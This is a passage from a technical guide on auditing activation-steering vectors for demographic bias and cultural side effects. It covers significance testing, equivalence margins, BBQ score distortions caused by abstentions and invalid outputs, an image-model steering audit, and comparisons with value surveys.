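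The number of random vectors limits how small the p-value can be. If the real vector changes the gap more than all 19 random vectors do, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 random vectors, each with its own set of replies. Random vectors are therefore more useful for explaining a gap change than for showing that it exists.

For the prompt condition, the developer writes an instruction such as "Reply warmly" and adjusts it until the replies are as warm, on average, as the steered ones. A weaker instruction might have smaller side effects only because it changes less. If the vector widens the gap, the other two conditions help to explain why:

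| Random vectors | Matched prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | Little change | The vector adds something beyond warmth |
| Little change | Gap widens | The model itself treats the groups differently when it is warm |
| Gap widens | Little change | Any disturbance of this size widens the gap |
| Gap widens | Gap widens | The gap is easy to widen, whatever the cause |

### A worked example

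Suppose a company's assistant decides on refund requests and the company wants to add a warmth vector. It tests 1,000 independent prompts in each of four cells, or 4,000 prompts in total, and gets these approval rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| With the vector | 71% | 62% | 9 points |

The gap change is 7 points. An approval rate p based on n independent prompts has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four cells add up:

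standard error = √[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.71 × 0.29 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 1,000] = 0.030

The standard error is about 3.0 points, so z = 7/3.0, or about 2.3, and the p-value is about 0.02. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 points. If this were the only test the company had planned, the result would be significant at the usual 5% level.

But suppose the company tested nine demographic categories at five strengths each, 45 tests in all. Even if the vector had no effect on any gap, about two tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0011, or a z of about 3.3, which the result does not meet.

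With the same approval rates, z would reach the threshold at about 2,000 prompts per cell. Even then, a true gap change of 7 points would reach it only about half the time, because chance would push the measured change below 7 points as often as above. Detecting the change 80% of the time would take about 3,150 prompts per cell.

The company has to count every test it ran, including those with uninteresting results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons in an analysis so that users can't count only the ones they want to report. It offers two alternatives to Bonferroni. Holm's method is less strict overall but applies the same threshold as Bonferroni to the smallest p-value, so this result still wouldn't be significant if it were the strongest of the 45. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among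 the significant results. Under it, a p-value of 0.02 would pass only if about 19 of the 45 results were at least that strong.

A better solution is to run fewer tests. All five strengths apply the same vector, so the company could fit a line through the gap changes at all five and test its slope. That leaves nine tests and a threshold of about 2.8, and each test uses the data from every strength. The company should still plot the points, because a straight line may fit badly. Ong and colleagues detected curvature for 12% to 23% of their prompts, compared with the 5% they would expect by chance.

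Detecting a default shift takes fewer prompts because it involves two cells instead of four. In the earlier nurse example, the share of women rose from 150 of 200 stories to 180 of 200. The standard error is 3.7 points, so the 15-point shift has a z of 4.0. But stories from a single prompt are evidence about that prompt only, so the company needs many different prompts to support a broader claim.

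### What matched prompts gain, and how repeated ones mislead

In the worked example, every cell contains different letters, so some of the noise comes from chance differences in the strength of the refund claims between cells. The company can avoid this by putting every letter through all four cells and calculating a gap change for each letter. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these gap changes divided by √n. If each pair of a letter's four outcomes has a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance by roughly 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error falls from 3.0 to 2.1 points and z rises to about 3.3, right at the threshold for 45 tests. Doubling the number of prompts would give the same gain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance.

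The gain from pairing can be much larger. Suppose an unsteered model approves 30% of loan applications from each of two groups, and its decisions differ in only 20 of 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. The standard error of the gap in approval rates is about 0.45 percentage points with pairing, but 2.05 points if the company treats the two sets of applications as independent. Getting the same precision without pairing would take about 21 times as many applications. Steering will probably make outcomes less similar, so pairing may help less when measuring a change in the gap.

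Pairing also reveals changes that don't show up in averages. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of the same model on math problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.12% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. In a refund system, flips like these would affect individual customers even if the approval rates stayed the same. The company should therefore report how many decisions flipped in each direction for each group.

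Repeated prompts cause the opposite problem, making results look more precise than they are. If the company writes 50 complaint letters and signs each with 20 names, it has 1,000 prompts but only 50 independent complaints. If the gap changes from the same letter have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 345 independent ones. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. To allow for this, the company can calculate clustered standard errors or, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, resample each question together with all its variants.

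Answers to the same prompt also vary at random, which adds noise. For a simple yes-or-no decision, the company can remove this noise by reading the model's probability of approval directly. Otherwise, it can average several answers per prompt. In an example by Miller, four answers per question halved the variance, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest came from differences between questions. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because that changes the behavior being tested.

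### Finding no effect is not the same as showing there is none

Suppose the company tests another category and finds a gap change of 1 point, again with a standard error of 3.0. This is far from significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with the 7-point change that caused concern in the worked example. If the sample is small enough, an audit will find no significant change for almost any vector.

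To show that an effect is small, the company needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest gap change it will accept. It has to choose this margin before seeing the results, based on what the outcome means for people. For instance, a margin of 3 points allows the difference between two groups to change by up to 30 approvals per 1,000 customers in each group. The company then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. For a gap change of 1 point, the interval runs from −4 to 6, so the vector does not pass.

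*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, calculates the smallest margin the data could support, which would be 6 points in this example. Reporting this figure lets readers apply their own standard, but the company still needs its own margin to make a decision.

If the true gap change is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = [(1.645 + 1.28) × s / margin]²

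where s is the standard deviation per prompt, about 0.96 in the worked example. For a margin of 3 points, that comes to about 8,700 independent prompts per cell, or 4,400 letters if pairing halves the variance. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. Singh gives a similar formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28, but it gives only about a 60% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, because the interval has to clear both limits.

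You don't need a Bonferroni correction to claim that all 45 gap changes are within the margin. Every test has to pass, so adding tests makes a false claim less likely, but it also makes it harder for a good vector to pass.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that regulatory audits should use equivalence tests, which put the burden of proof on the company. With an ordinary significance test, a firm can pass by collecting too little data, or fail over a trivial gap because its dataset is very large.

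The same audit can reach different conclusions for different groups, so passing a test for gender doesn't replace testing for nationality. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how group differences in a hosted model's answers changed over about a year. It could rule out a change of 0.20 standard deviations or more for the female, Latinx and Roma comparisons, but not for the French, Han Chinese and Kurdish ones. It could not rule out a change of 0.10 or more for any group.

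Before trusting a clean result, the company should check that its audit can detect a known problem. Luo and colleagues recommend adding directions with a known amount of the effect and reporting how much is needed for the test to detect them. For a bias audit, the company could mix a small amount of a gender direction into the warmth vector and gradually increase it until the audit detects it. If the audit misses even a large amount, a clean result for the original vector is only weak evidence that it has no gender association.

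### An audit of a steered image model

The most thorough published example of this kind of audit comes from image models. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, October 2026) tests SteerViT, an image encoder that takes a picture and a phrase such as "the red car" and produces a heatmap of where the phrase applies. Text steers the encoder through adapters, small trained layers added to a fixed network. SteerViT doesn't use a contrastive vector, so a developer can't use the results to predict how biased a warmth vector will be, but could copy much of the audit's design.

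The researchers arranged four people in a two-by-two grid and recorded which person the heatmap highlighted most. In the strictest version, the four images were synthetic and identical except for one attribute, such as perceived race. They tested every set in four rotations so that a preference for one corner couldn't be mistaken for a preference for a group. These image sets serve the same purpose as complaint letters that differ only in the name.

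The adapters have a strength setting from 0 to 1, and at 0 the model behaves exactly like the original network. The table shows two results on the synthetic images. The first is how much more often, in percentage points, the model selected the Black person for words such as "criminal" and "thief" than for occupation words. The second is how often the model selected a woman for "the person" in a grid of two women and two men.

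| Steering strength | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime words minus occupation words | 0 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| "The person" selects a woman | 55.5% | 74.0% | 47.4% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The steady rise in the first row is good evidence that steering causes the association. The zero at the start is weaker evidence, because the phrase has no effect on the unsteered model, so the heatmap must be the same for every word. The second row's starting point is more useful. Without steering, the model slightly favored women, so its strong preference for men at full strength must come from the steering. This is a default shift, since the phrase names no gender.

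The second row also shows why testing one strength is not enough. Steering made the model select women more often at a strength of 0.3 but less often at full strength. A developer who tested only the weaker setting would have predicted the wrong direction for the effect at full strength.

The comparison with occupation words is also needed because the Black person was selected more often than chance even for those words. Comparing crime words only with chance would have exaggerated the effect specific to crime words.

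The choice of words added much more uncertainty than the choice of images. When the researchers resampled only the images, using 300 sets, the 95% confidence interval for the crime-word effect was 7.8 to 10.4 points. When they used all the sets but also resampled the words, it widened to 1.1 to 17.2 points. An audit with thousands of names but only a few letter templates could likewise appear more precise than it is.

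Finally, they repeated the tests on ordinary photographs. In 3,096 photos with both men and women, 48.8% of the people were women, but "the person" selected a woman only 24.5% of the time. With steering off, the figure was 58.7%. The crime-word effect also appeared in real photos but shrank to 2.6 points. The controlled images therefore showed the right direction but greatly overstated the size. For a warmth vector, the equivalent check would use real customer letters, with permission and with personal details removed.

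The audit has some limits. Annotators assigned race and gender to the people in the real photos based on appearance, which may not match how those people identify. The main tests also used the most biased of the seven released versions of SteerViT. The other six also showed the crime-word effect, ranging from 2.4 to 6.3 points.

### A vector can pass the standard test and fail on different prompts

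*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) calls a vector specific if it changes only what it should, and distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model remains fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means closely related behavior stays the same under standard conditions. Robustness specificity means this related behavior also stays the same when the prompts change.

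One of their experiments steered four models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The researchers also measured a related behavior, answering correctly from memory. With no text in the prompt, steering had little effect on accuracy, changing it by between −7 and +5 percentage points across five steering methods. The researchers then added a text on the same topic that didn't answer the question. For example, a question about who won a basketball championship in 1994 came with a text naming the 1996 winner. With these texts, steering reduced accuracy by 10 to 25 points in every model with every method. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary difference-in-means vector lowered accuracy by 1 point without a text and by 21 points with an irrelevant one.

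They did not test for demographic bias, but the same distinction is useful there:

| Kind of specificity | Question for a bias audit |
|---|---|
| General | Does the steered model still write well and answer factual questions? |
| Control | Do defaults and gaps stay within the margin on the standard prompts? |
| Robustness | Do they stay within the margin when the wording or setting changes? |

The wording of a prompt can greatly change an audit's result. In the SteerViT audit, Azizi and colleagues put the same words into four templates and measured how much more often each phrase selected the Black person than the same template with "person" did. For "suspicious person", the difference was 25.3 points in the form "a suspicious person" and −1.6 points in the form "find suspicious person", so an audit that used only the second form would have missed the association.

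For a warmth vector, the developer could vary the length and tone of the letters, where the customer's name appears, and the assistant's setup instructions. Some tests should place the complaint late in a longer conversation, or mention the group in a detail unrelated to the request. Real customers will produce ordinary variations like these without trying to cause trouble.

A different person should write these prompts, and the developer should not use them to choose the vector or its strength. If the vector fails and the developer adjusts it, the next version needs new prompts, because the old ones no longer provide an independent test.

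## Read bias scores without being misled by refusals and broken outputs

Many developers will want to run a standard benchmark as well as their own prompts, and BBQ is the usual choice. Its bias score falls if steering makes a model stereotype less, but it can also fall if the model answers fewer questions.

### How the score can fall while stereotyping rises

*BBQ* pairs each scenario with two opposite questions, such as who is bad at math and who is good at it. If the scenario involves a girl and a boy, the biased answers are the girl for the first question and the boy for the second. A model that always picks the girl gives one biased and one counter-stereotyped answer, which cancel in the bias score.

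The benchmark has one score for disambiguated questions, where the text settles the answer, and one for ambiguous questions, where it doesn't:

s_DIS = 2 × (biased answers / answers that name a group) − 1

s_AMB = (1 − accuracy) × s_DIS

In the second formula, s_DIS is the same ratio calculated only on the ambiguous questions. It ranges from −1, if every committed answer (one that names a group) goes against the stereotype, to 1, if every one follows it. The score's designers multiply this ratio by 1 − accuracy because biased answers do more harm if they happen more often.

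On an ambiguous question the only correct answer is an abstention such as "cannot be determined". As long as every reply is readable, 1 − accuracy is therefore just the share of questions on which the model names a group. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 ambiguous questions with and without a vector:

| | Abstains | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | s_AMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 600 | 280 | 120 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
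| With the vector | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

The overall score halves, even though the stereotyped share of committed answers rises from 70% to 90% and the score for committed answers alone doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

The lower score reflects an improvement, since the model now gives 90 stereotyped answers instead of 280. But the improvement comes entirely from abstaining, so it may disappear in tasks where the model has to choose an answer.

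The rise to 90% also doesn't prove that the model has become more prejudiced. The table would look the same if the vector had only turned 190 stereotyped and 110 counter-stereotyped answers into abstentions. In that case, the percentage would have risen because the model stopped answering the questions on which it was more balanced. To test whether the model has become more prejudiced, the developer can remove the "unknown" option and make it choose between the groups on all 1,000 questions.

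A simple calculation splits the change in stereotyped answers, here from 28% to 9% of all questions, into two parts:

- abstaining more: −(0.90 − 0.60) × 0.70 = −21 points
- choosing differently among committed answers: (1 − 0.90) × (0.90 − 0.70) = +2 points.

Abstention accounts for more than the whole fall of 19 points.

### Vectors for refusal, caution and hallucination

These vectors are especially likely to distort the score because they are meant to change whether a model answers. For example, a hallucination vector built by contrasting unsupported claims with admissions of not knowing could make "cannot be determined" a more likely answer to every question, whoever it is about.

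A vector that reduces refusals can raise the bias score even when the share of biased answers among those the model commits to stays the same. If a model abstains on 90% of ambiguous questions and 70% of its committed answers are biased, its bias score on those questions, s_AMB, is 0.04. If the vector lowers abstention to 60% and the biased share stays at 70%, the score quadruples to 0.16. Users will see more stereotyped answers, but the vector has exposed a preference the model already had.

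Chat models may be particularly prone to this. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared 30 models on more than a million prompts and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, mainly makes models abstain. A chat model may therefore have a low bias score because it abstains, and steering can change that behavior, as Lu and Rimsky saw when refusals hid the content of Llama 2's answers.

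### How often abstention explains the result

The most detailed evidence comes from Li, Song and colleagues in *Beyond Bias Scores* (October 2026), a different paper from the 2025 study of small models with the same main title. They subtracted average activations for non-stereotyped answers from those for stereotyped ones, then projected out the resulting direction. Because they tested vectors for reducing bias, their figures may not carry over to a vector for warmth or honesty.

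In the main test, on Qwen2.5-7B, the bias score for ambiguous questions (s_AMB) fell in all 11 categories, while the score for disambiguated questions (s_DIS) fell in only eight. A lower score doesn't always mean less bias, because a negative score means that answers go against the stereotype. In four of those eight categories, s_DIS moved away from zero. For race, it went from −0.023 to −0.051.

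Dividing s_AMB by the share of questions answered gives the score for committed answers alone. That score fell in 10 of the 11 categories, which suggests a milder conclusion than the researchers' view that abstention drove most of the apparent improvement in settings like this one. The exception was religion, where the score for committed answers rose from 0.089 to 0.148. There, s_AMB barely moved, from 0.075 to 0.072, but the share of questions answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%.

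The damage is clearer on disambiguated questions, where abstaining is a mistake. The researchers checked 250 ambiguous and 250 disambiguated questions in each of six categories. Steering turned 23.1% of the ambiguous answers and 20.8% of the disambiguated ones into "unknown", so overall the model hardly distinguished between questions it should and shouldn't have answered. But 290 of the 312 wrong abstentions were in religion and gender identity. In religion, the steered model got only 8.4% of the disambiguated questions right, which an average over all categories would have hidden.

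This was an extreme setting. Projection at strength 1 removes a direction, but the researchers used strength 8, which pushes activations far past zero in the opposite direction. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 11.6 to 57.4. Across 99 combinations of settings, abstention typically explained only 4% of the change in stereotyped answers, but it explained more than half of the change in 17% of the combinations and more than 100% in 11%.

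Those percentages also depend on what counts as a stereotyped answer. For age, the BBQ scores imply that the stereotyped share of committed answers fell from 68% to 58%, but a separate count for the same intervention implies that it rose from 53% to 61%. That count probably measures how often the model names the stereotyped group, whether or not the question is negative. The 17% and 11% seem to be based on it, so they are rough guides at best.

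The settings that lowered the reported score most also tended to reduce the answer rate most (rank correlation 0.64), so a developer who picks the vector with the best score may be picking the one that makes the model abstain most. The effect varied by model. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering barely changed the answer rate in five of six categories, but it lowered s_DIS in all six and often pushed it past zero. In one category the score went from 0.083 to −0.381, replacing a slight stereotyped preference with a strong opposite one.

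A prompt can cause the same problem without a steering vector. On the age questions, an instruction to abstain raised the share of "unknown" answers from 2.1% to 23.4% and cut stereotyped answers from 52.1% to 32.4%. By the calculation above, abstention accounts for a little over half of that fall.

### Forced choice, wording and scoring rules

One of Li and colleagues' disambiguated questions asks which friend is a religious extremist. They scored each option by its average log-probability per token, where numbers closer to zero mean a likelier answer:

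| Option | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| The Muslim friend | −0.85 | −10.24 |
| The Buddhist friend | −3.44 | −7.77 |
| Not known | −18.23 | −6.88 |

The steered model abstains when it has a free choice. When it has to choose a friend, it switches from the Muslim to the Buddhist, so the vector changed its preference as well as its willingness to answer. The chosen option's average probability per token also fell from about 43% to 0.1%, so the steered model would probably have written something that isn't on the list if it had generated its own reply.

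In two of the 11 categories, the significance of steering's effect differed between free choice, which includes an "unknown" option, and forced choice, which doesn't. For age, the effect was highly significant under free choice and not significant under forced choice (p = 0.10), as one would expect if the vector mostly caused abstention. For combinations of race and gender, the effect was significant only under forced choice. These p-values come from large samples, so they don't show how big the effects were.

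The scoring rule matters too, because "unknown" options are often longer than the names of groups. Suppose "cannot be determined" has four tokens with a log-probability of −1 each, and "my son" has two tokens with −1.5 each. The averages are −1 and −1.5, so the model abstains. The sums are −4 and −3, so it chooses the son. On one sample of 600 questions, the researchers compared three rules:

| Scoring rule | Change in stereotyped answers | Change in "unknown" answers |
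|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | −6.7 points | +20.2 points |
| Sum over tokens | 0 | +2.1 points |
| First token only | +1.4 points | −0.5 points |

The vector and the questions were the same each time. In a broader comparison, averages and sums agreed on the direction of the effect in five of six categories. Rewording the options could also reverse a result. For disability, the measured effect was −0.347 with the original options, −0.567 with shortened ones and +0.073 with synthetic ones.

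A developer should choose one rule for handling refusals and broken outputs and one wording for the test in advance, then repeat the test with a different rule and a different wording. If the conclusion changes, the result reflects the test more than the vector.

### When a vector is tuned to the test

Siddique and colleagues chose the layers and strengths of their BBQ-trained vectors by accuracy on other BBQ questions, then tried the vectors on two further benchmarks. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and counts non-stereotyped answers. For StereoSet they used a score that combines stereotyping with the ability to prefer sensible text, with 100 as the ideal. The table gives averages over the categories tested:

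| Benchmark | No steering | With steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 52.1 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| CLEAR-Bias | 68.5 | 76.8 | 8.3 |
| StereoSet | 70.6 | 71.6 | 1.0 |

(The gains come from unrounded averages.) The last gain combines improvements of 4.3 points for gender and 3.0 for race with a 4.1-point worsening for religion.

The obvious explanation is that the vectors are partly specific to BBQ. Each contrast pair was a BBQ question with two different answer letters, so the vectors may encode patterns that help with that format. The gain on CLEAR-Bias shows that they also encode something more general, although some of its questions are multiple choice too.

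Abstention could also explain the rise in BBQ accuracy. The paper reports one accuracy figure that combines ambiguous and disambiguated questions, and a model that always abstained would score about 50%, nearly as high as the unsteered model. Suppose accuracy rose from 30% to 80% on ambiguous questions but fell from 74% to 50% on disambiguated ones. Overall accuracy would rise from 52% to 65%, close to the real result, even though the model had become much worse at finding answers given in the text. StereoSet has no "unknown" option, so a vector that worked by encouraging abstention would do little to improve scores there. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that steering did not consistently change StereoSet's stereotype score.

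However, StereoSet uses a different scale, so a gain of 1.0 there isn't strictly comparable with 12.8 on BBQ. Training on BBQ also doesn't always transfer poorly. When Siddique and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same BBQ data, it gained 6.2 points on BBQ and 8.8 on StereoSet. But its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by 23.4 points, compared with 3.9 for steering.

The same problem arises with a warmth vector if its developer uses BBQ to choose the layer or strength. The final test should then use a different benchmark, preferably one with no option to abstain.

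### Which answers disappear

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

Suppose a model chooses the stereotype 50% of the time, the anti-stereotype 30% and an unrelated option 20%. A steering vector then cuts unrelated answers to 2% and raises anti-stereotyped answers to 48%. The model still chooses the stereotype 50% of the time, but the stereotyped share of the meaningful answers falls from 62.5% to 51%, which looks like almost perfect balance.

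Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, which would make a vector aimed at one behavior disturb others too. Whether or not they are right, the comparison between base and chat models is a good reason to test a vector on the chat model if it will be used there.

### Outputs that aren't answers

Steering can also break the output. *BBQ* excludes replies that match none of the options, which removed three examples, or 0.005% of the data, in its original tests. Steered models can produce far more of these invalid replies. In *Noise Out, Bias In*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) steered language models that write by filling in blanks over many passes. For two of the racial groups they tested, 93.8% and 96.1% of the outputs were invalid. Most of the failures in the 96.1% case were repeated answer letters.

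Invalid outputs distort the BBQ score whether or not the developer excludes them, and a reader can't tell from the score that the model is broken. The unsteered model in the earlier example had an s_AMB of 0.16. Suppose a steering vector makes it produce 600 abstentions, 70 stereotyped answers, 30 counter-stereotyped answers and 300 gibberish outputs. If the developer counts gibberish as wrong answers, accuracy is still 60% and the score is still 0.16, although stereotyped answers have fallen by three quarters. If the developer discards the gibberish, accuracy rises to 86% and the score drops to 0.06.

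Invalid outputs can distort other scores even more. On one benchmark, Hashmi and colleagues subtracted the share of safe answers from the share of stigmatizing ones, and the unsteered model scored −44.3 points. A steered run with no valid answers scores zero, so steering appears to have increased bias by 44.3 points. The researchers rightly call this a scoring failure. If the unsteered model had scored +44.3, the same invalid outputs would have appeared to eliminate the bias.

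The scoring code also needs checking. *MASCRDM* (2026), a system for finding compliance risks during model training, avoids dividing by zero in the BBQ formula by setting the denominator to at least one. The formula then gives a model that abstains on every disambiguated question a score of −100, the same as a model that contradicts the stereotype every time.

The parser, the code that extracts an answer from a reply, can change the result too. An early parser in the study by Hashmi and colleagues took the first A, B or C anywhere in the text, so it counted malformed prose as answers. They replaced it with one that accepted only replies beginning with an answer letter. For one steered model, when the parser also accepted sentences such as "The correct answer is B", invalid outputs fell from 19.0% to 7.5% and the measured gap between groups widened from 25.8 to 30.8 points. Answer order mattered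 even more. In their main test, the gap was 39.5 points when the targeted group was option A, but averaged 5.3 points when that group was option B or C.

Vectors built from questions that left out race shifted answers about all seven racial stigmas tested. But answers to prompts that mentioned no stigma shifted almost as much. By the researchers' measure, the gap was 48.6 points for those prompts and 50.3 for prompts about race. The vectors seem to have controlled which answer the model gave, regardless of whom the question was about. Without the neutral prompts, a tester could easily have mistaken this for a change in the model's racial bias.

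### What to report

The basic report is a count of every reply, with nothing dropped from the total. Here is how it might look for a made-up caution vector, with the ambiguous results from the first example:

| Questions | Steering | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Abstains | Invalid | Stereotyped under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Off | 28% | 12% | 60% | 0% | 66% |
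| Ambiguous | On | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0% | 66% |
| Disambiguated | Off | 47% | 43% | 10% | 0% | 52% |
| Disambiguated | On | 31% | 28% | 39% | 2% | 52% |

The forced-choice column suggests that the model's overall preference between the groups hasn't changed. The vector has made the model answer less often, even when the text contains the answer. Readers could not have learned either of these things from a published s_AMB of 0.08.

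For disambiguated questions, the report should also give accuracy separately for cases where the right answer fits the stereotype and cases where it doesn't, as *BBQ* does. It should give all of these figures for each category, and it can put the published scores next to them so that readers can compare studies.

Evaluators should also count abstentions separately for each group. An abstention in a refund system leaves a particular customer without a decision, whereas an abstention on BBQ only avoids choosing one of the people in the question. If a caution vector makes the assistant say "I can't determine whether you qualify" to 10% of one group and 20% of another, the assistant is treating the groups differently, even if approval rates are equal among the customers who got an answer.

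Finally, people should read a random sample of the replies without knowing which ones were steered. They should also read extra examples of invalid replies and of answers that became abstentions. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares model text before and after interventions such as knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model. The side effects it reports include promotional content and occasional hate speech that barely registered in single-token scores.

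Reading the replies can also help correct the categories. The code may count a reply such as "I can't say for certain, but it was probably the grandfather" as an abstention, while anyone who reads it may see a stereotype. Two people should label the same replies separately, because they may disagree about such cases. Even if they read 100 replies and find no problems, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 3%.

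## Test for shifts in cultural assumptions

A developer can test for a gender gap by changing Emily to James in the same letter, but cultures don't form a pair that can be swapped this way. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses survey data from 92 countries. None of these countries is a neutral baseline, and people within each one also differ by region, religion and class. Changing Emily to Anjali would show how the model responds to a customer with an Indian name, but not whether its replies are written as if everyone celebrates Christmas or as if a reasonable customer complains bluntly.

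Many target behaviors are also cultural norms. People disagree about how direct an honest answer should be and about when agreeing with someone is flattery rather than good manners.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have steered an ordinary behavior, such as warmth or honesty, and then measured cultural side effects. Researchers have instead built vectors for cultures, or tested whether vectors computed in English work in other languages. A developer can use their methods, but their results don't show how large the cultural side effects of a warmth vector would be.

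### When less deference is the goal

Suppose a developer builds a vector to reduce sycophancy. A user writes that her father wants her to turn down a job abroad, and asks how to answer him. Without the vector, the model suggests thanking him for his concern and raising her own view gently. With it, the model advises her to tell him plainly that the decision is hers.

On one view, the vector is working as intended, because the developer wanted less deference and it would be odd to exempt deference to parents. Any such vector will also change replies most where deference was most common, so an uneven effect isn't a fault in itself. A model that respectfully agrees with a grandfather who has the dose of a medicine wrong could do serious harm in any culture.

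On the other view, the developer wanted the model to stop endorsing false claims, and the father hasn't made any. Softening a disagreement with a parent is ordinary politeness in many families. The vector has replaced that norm with a different one, and users who already share the new norm will hardly notice the change.

Much of the conflict goes away if the developer scores the content of a reply separately from its manner. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) tests four models for sycophancy on 50 Hindi prompts and 50 matching English ones, with each set divided into 15 factual questions, 15 opinion questions and 20 requests for advice. If the developer divided prompts in a similar way, less agreement on factual questions would count as the target behavior, while less deference in advice would need further review. For questions that will stay disputed, such as whether an aging parent should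 move into a care home, the developer should write down the intended behavior in advance and ask people from the cultures concerned to judge the replies.

### Distance from survey answers

The first test compares the model's answers to survey questions with those of real populations. The usual source is the World Values Survey, whose seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2021 and contained 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026).

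Suppose a question about how important it is for children to obey their parents has three possible answers. The developer asks it many times with and without the vector, then compares the shares with those in two countries. A simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

distance(p, q) = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + |p₃ − q₃|)

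| | Very | Fairly | Not very | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| With the vector | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Country A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Country B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | | |

Before steering, changing 10% of the model's answers would have made them match country A's. With the vector applied, 30% would have to change, and the model's answers are now close to country B's instead.

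The steered answers are even closer to an equal three-way split, at a distance of 0.07 compared with 0.17 before steering, so the vector may have made the answers more random rather than given the model country B's values. To tell which, the developer can add questions on which country B's answers are very one-sided, and run the same test with random vectors.

The number of repeats matters too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, puts each question to each model 20 times. That may be enough for an average over many questions, but not for a single question. In the example, two batches of 20 unsteered answers would differ by about 0.17 on average by chance, and the distance between the steered and unsteered shares is only 0.2. With 500 answers per batch, the chance difference falls to about 0.03.

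Some studies compare average answers instead of the share of responses each answer receives, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) examines both approaches. An average can hide a complete mismatch. If half of a country answers 1 and the other half answers 3, its average is 2, the same as for a model that always answers 2. The total variation distance, which compares shares, is 1 in this case, the largest possible. But it ignores the order of the answers, so a move from "very" to "not very" counts the same as a move from "very" to "fairly".

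### Why survey results can mislead

Survey designers wrote these questions for people, and models often avoid answering them. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) asked three small models to answer as people from particular countries. Llama-3.2-3B refused 10% of the time when the prompt only named the country and 30% of the time when the prompt gave a detailed profile. Qwen-3-4B answered 5 or 6, the middle of a ten-point scale, 40% of the time.

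Refusals also tend to affect the questions that best separate cultures. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a Llama model refused the two most value-laden questions, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused one about national pride. If a model always refuses a question, its responses don't vary, so a careless analysis would rate the question as perfectly reliable. A vector that changes how often a model refuses could therefore appear to change the model's culture.

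Making the model choose between two options avoids refusals. Dang and colleagues turned ten survey topics into 600 two-option dilemmas and measured the probability the model gave to each option's letter. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. But a forced choice may not measure the same thing as the original survey question. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, the two sets of answers were significantly related for only six of the ten topics.

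Answers can also depend on the wording. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that evaluations of cultural alignment are unreliable. To check stability, the developer can reword the questions and reverse the order of the answer options. If these changes alone shift the unsteered model's results by 0.2, a shift of 0.2 under steering is weak evidence of a steering effect. The national figures come from the original wording, so the developer should use only that wording to measure the model's distance from them.

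Treating nations as cultures is probably the hardest problem to fix. If a vector moves the model toward the views of young graduates everywhere, the model will also move closer to countries with many young graduates, and a national comparison will make this look like a shift toward those nations. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares models with people of different social backgrounds as well as different nationalities, which would help distinguish a demographic shift from a national one. It also raises the question of measurement invariance, or whether a survey question measures the same thing in every culture. If it doesn't, even a precise distance between the model and a country is hard to interpret.

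### Directions for cultural values

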